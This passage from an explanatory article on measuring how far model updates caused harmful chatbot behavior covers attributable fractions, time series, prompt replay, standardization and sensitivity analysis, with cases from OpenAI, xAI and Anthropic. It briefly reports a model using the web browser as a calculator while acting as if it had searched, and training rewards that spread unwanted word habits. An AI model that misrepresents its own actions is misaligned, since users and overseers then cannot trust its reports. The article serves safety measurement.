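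After a later model, GPT-5.4, used the words even more, OpenAI found that most of the mentions came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to mention goblins as any other response. The attributable fraction within Nerdy responses is therefore 99%, and the population attributable fraction is 66%. People who choose that setting may also talk about fantasy more often, which would make both fractions too high.

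However, the Nerdy training also caused some of the goblin mentions in other users' conversations, so the other personalities were not a clean control. OpenAI had rewarded Nerdy responses in a way that favored creature words. As mentions rose with the Nerdy prompt during training, they rose by almost the same proportion without it. The 66% is therefore an estimate of the share that would disappear if OpenAI withdrew the setting, and the share due to the training is probably higher.

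Later events support this. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, because OpenAI had started training that model before finding the cause.

### What the dates can establish

A simple comparison of rates before and after an update assumes that the rate would otherwise have stayed the same. An *interrupted time series* replaces this with the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. If the update comes in week T, the rate in week t is

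$$r_t = a + bt + D_t\,[\,c + d(t - T)\,]$$

where D_t is 0 before the update and 1 afterwards. The first part, a + bt, is the earlier trend. The numbers c and d measure the immediate jump and any change in slope. The attributable fraction in a later week is the part in brackets divided by r_t.

Suppose the rate of harmful replies had been rising by 0.1 percentage points a week and reached 2% just before an update. Five weeks later it is 4%. If we simply compare the two rates, the update accounts for 50% of the harmful replies. But the trend would have brought the rate to 2.5% without the update, so the update accounts for about 38%.

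This method needs a long, stable record. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT across four models in the GPT-5 series. The typical variation between weeks with the same model was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, but the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also edited system prompts during these periods, so some of the weekly variation may come from smaller updates.

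The evidence that an update increased harmful behavior is stronger if the rate returns to its old level when the company withdraws the update, because any coincidental cause would have to end at the same time. Doctors use the same reasoning when they stop a suspected drug, and the evidence is stronger still if the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again. A company can't responsibly give users a harmful update twice, but it can restore the update in a private copy of the model to see whether the behavior returns.

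In 2025, xAI and OpenAI each made several changes close together. In July, xAI switched Grok off, removed the old instructions and restructured the rest of the system before turning it back on. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt less than a day before it began restoring the earlier version. Even a complete record of how often each model behaved harmfully would not clearly separate the effects of these changes.

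Staggered changes are easier to untangle. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults that made its coding tool worse, though not harmful, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a limit on the length of its messages. The dates overlap only in part:

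| Period | Less reasoning | Deleted reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26 to April 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 7 to 9 | No | Yes | No |
| April 10 to 15 | No | No | No |
| April 16 to 19 | No | No | Yes |

Each fault was the only one active on some days. The bug also affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so other sessions from the same days could serve as a control. The dates are less useful for the length limit, because Anthropic released a new model on the same day.

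At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems. It later removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and found that the length limit lowered the score on one test by 3%. As with triggers, an experiment like this should also change a few harmless lines, in case any edit of that size alters the score.

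### Replaying logged prompts

Companies that have kept users' messages don't have to rely on dates. They can give the same messages to two versions of the system that differ by only one change and score both sets of replies with the same judge. For the July incident, xAI could replay posts from X with and without the three passages. For GPT-4o, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the new feedback reward.

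Williams and colleagues replayed conversations in this way to predict how a new model would behave. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and judged only that reply. Their results also help to explain changes that had already happened. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for hateful content and harassment around the switch from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1:

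| Model and conversations | Hate | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in actual use | 11.4 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.1 in actual use | 38.0 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5 replayed on conversations from its own period | 12.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.1 replayed on GPT-5's conversations | 20.2 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5.1 replayed on conversations from its own period | 37.9 | 34.2 |

In actual use, hateful replies more than tripled, so the attributable fraction for the new model is 70%. With GPT-5's conversations held fixed, the rate rose only from 12.2 to 20.2, so the fraction is 40%. If each replay covered about 200,000 replies, the 95% interval for the 40% is roughly 0% to 64%.

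The rest of the increase came with the conversations from GPT-5.1's period. ChatGPT's users or their requests may have changed, but those conversations also contain GPT-5.1's earlier replies, which may have led users toward hateful content. A replay that changes only the next reply doesn't measure this effect, as with Adam Raine's messages, and it wouldn't in threads where Grok had already posted.

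The replay is less believable for harassment. Even on conversations from its own period, GPT-5.1 produced harassment at less than half the real rate, so something in the replay differed from actual use. This kind of check against known results is essential. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were about ten times as large.

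If replay misestimated both rates by the same factor of 1.5, the error would cancel in their ratio. If it misestimated only one, a true attributable fraction of 67% could come out anywhere from 50% to 78%. Investigators should therefore compare one replay with another rather than with the rate in actual use. For example, one category of behavior was using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The previous model's rate in actual use was 11.0, so this looked like an 85% reduction, but GPT-5.4's actual rate after release was 35.2.

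Outside researchers can also try replays. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect a tenfold increase, but not to tell whether a cause doubled the rate.

### When the users and the detection change

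News of an incident brings people who want to see it for themselves. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in nine days and 4.4 million in the next nine, after Musk posted images that drew attention to the feature. They estimate that at least 41% of the later images sexualized women, but give no share for the earlier ones. If the share was the same in both periods, Grok had become no more likely to produce such an image, and the 14-fold rise in their number was due to demand.

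Companies also search more thoroughly for harmful behavior after an incident. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress in early 2025 but began to do so later. A count of detected cases would have risen even if the model had stayed the same. To avoid this, a company can have one judge score old and new logs together, with no indication of which replies came after the update.

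A change in the mix of prompts requires a different correction. In an invented example, a chatbot's logs contain 100,000 prompts from before an update and 100,000 from after it. The update makes the news, and provocative prompts rise from 5% to 30% of the total:

| Period | Prompts | Number | Harmful replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Provocative | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
| Before | Ordinary | 95,000 | 190 | 0.2% |
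| After | Provocative | 30,000 | 2,400 | 8% |
| After | Ordinary | 70,000 | 140 | 0.2% |

Harmful replies rise from 390 to 2,540 after the update, so the crude attributable fraction is 85%. But the update only doubled the rate of harmful replies to provocative prompts and did not change the rate for ordinary ones.

*Standardization* applies the rates from both periods to the same mix of prompts. With the earlier mix, the updated model would give 8% of 5,000 plus 0.2% of 95,000, or 590 harmful replies. The actual number was 390, so the fraction due to the update is 200/590, or 34%. With the later mix, the old model would have given 4% of 30,000 plus 0.2% of 70,000, or 1,340 harmful replies. The actual number was 2,540, so the fraction is 47%.

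The 34% estimates the update's share of harmful replies under normal traffic, which is what a developer planning a similar update needs. The 47% is the share of harmful replies actually given after the update that the old model would have avoided on the same prompts. The crude 85% is also useful if the extra provocative prompts arrived only because the update had caused a scandal. The new mix of prompts is then an effect of the update rather than a confounder, because neither the extra prompts nor the replies to them would have existed without it.

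### Confounders that nobody recorded

Standardization corrects only for differences recorded in the logs. The provocative prompts after the update might also have been more skillfully written, for example because users had copied successful ones from each other. *Sensitivity analysis* calculates how large such an unrecorded difference would have to be to change the conclusion.

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the *E-value* for this purpose in 2017. Suppose a hidden feature is x times as common in prompts after the update as before it, and multiplies the rate of harmful replies by y. It can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

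$$B = \frac{xy}{x + y - 1}$$

The E-value is the size that x and y would both need for the feature to explain the whole effect. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR - 1)}$$

With the later mix, the risk ratio is 2,540/1,340, or 1.90, and the E-value is 1.90 + √(1.90 × 0.90), or about 3.2. To explain the whole result, skillful prompts would have to be about 3.2 times as common after the update and about 3.2 times as likely to draw a harmful reply as others in the same category. If one ratio were smaller, the other would have to be larger. A weaker feature could still explain part of the result. If x and y are both 2, B is 1.33, and the attributable fraction could fall from 47% to 30%.

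An E-value of 3.2 would be fairly reassuring in many medical studies, where researchers have already adjusted for the main risk factors. It is much less reassuring after a public scandal, because a trick that almost nobody knew can become a hundred times as common overnight.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed another approach using matched pairs. Suppose investigators match each harmful reply with a harmless reply to a similar prompt and note which replies came after the update. Suppose they find 140 pairs in which only the harmful reply came after the update, 60 in which only the harmless one did, and 70 in which both did. If the update had no effect and the matching were perfect, the first two numbers would be about equal.

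Rosenbaum's number Γ (gamma) measures how imperfect the matching might be. If Γ is 2, a hidden difference between two matched prompts could make one's odds of arriving after the update up to twice the other's. Even if the update did nothing, the harmful reply could then be the later one in up to Γ/(1 + Γ), or two thirds, of the 200 pairs with one reply from each period.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Using Case Description Information to Reduce Sensitivity to Bias*, apply this method to the attributable fraction. Investigators suppose that the update caused a certain number of the 140 harmful replies, set those pairs aside, and test whether chance and a hidden difference of size Γ could explain the remaining imbalance. The smallest number that passes the test is a lower limit on how many replies the update caused. In the example, 210 harmful replies came after the update, and the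 95% lower limits are:

| Γ | Replies due to the update | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 61 | At least 29% |
| 1.5 | At least 24 | At least 11% |
| 2 | At least 0 | At least 0% |

The calculation assumes monotonicity. It also shows how little hidden bias would be needed here to remove the evidence for any effect.

Chen and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by distinguishing types of case. They study alcohol and breast cancer, where one likely mechanism would produce only tumors that respond to hormones, so they test those tumors separately and then combine the results. An investigator of the July incident could likewise separate replies that echo an extremist post from other harmful replies, because the instruction to reflect a post's tone should mainly increase the first kind. The method can mislead if the exposure changes a case from one type to another, so Chen and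 colleagues add a second sensitivity parameter to account for this. For example, the instruction might turn a reply that would have been abusive anyway into one that echoes the post.

Hidden confounding can be detected with a *negative control*, a comparison in which the suspected cause could have no effect but the confounder could. Suppose the company in the log example runs a second chatbot that did not receive the update, and its rate of harmful replies to provocative prompts rose by 20% over the same days. The prompts had probably become more effective at eliciting harmful replies. If the change raised both chatbots' rates by the same proportion, the old version of the first chatbot would have given 1,440 harmful replies to provocative prompts instead of 1,200, and the attributable fraction would fall from 47% to 38%.

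That correction is too small if people came to provoke the chatbot because it was in the news. Investigators can also repeat the analysis with a false update date, such as a week before the real one. If an effect appeared at the false date, the original result could reflect an existing trend instead of the update. But a false date before the incident cannot reveal confounding from the news coverage, which had not yet begun.
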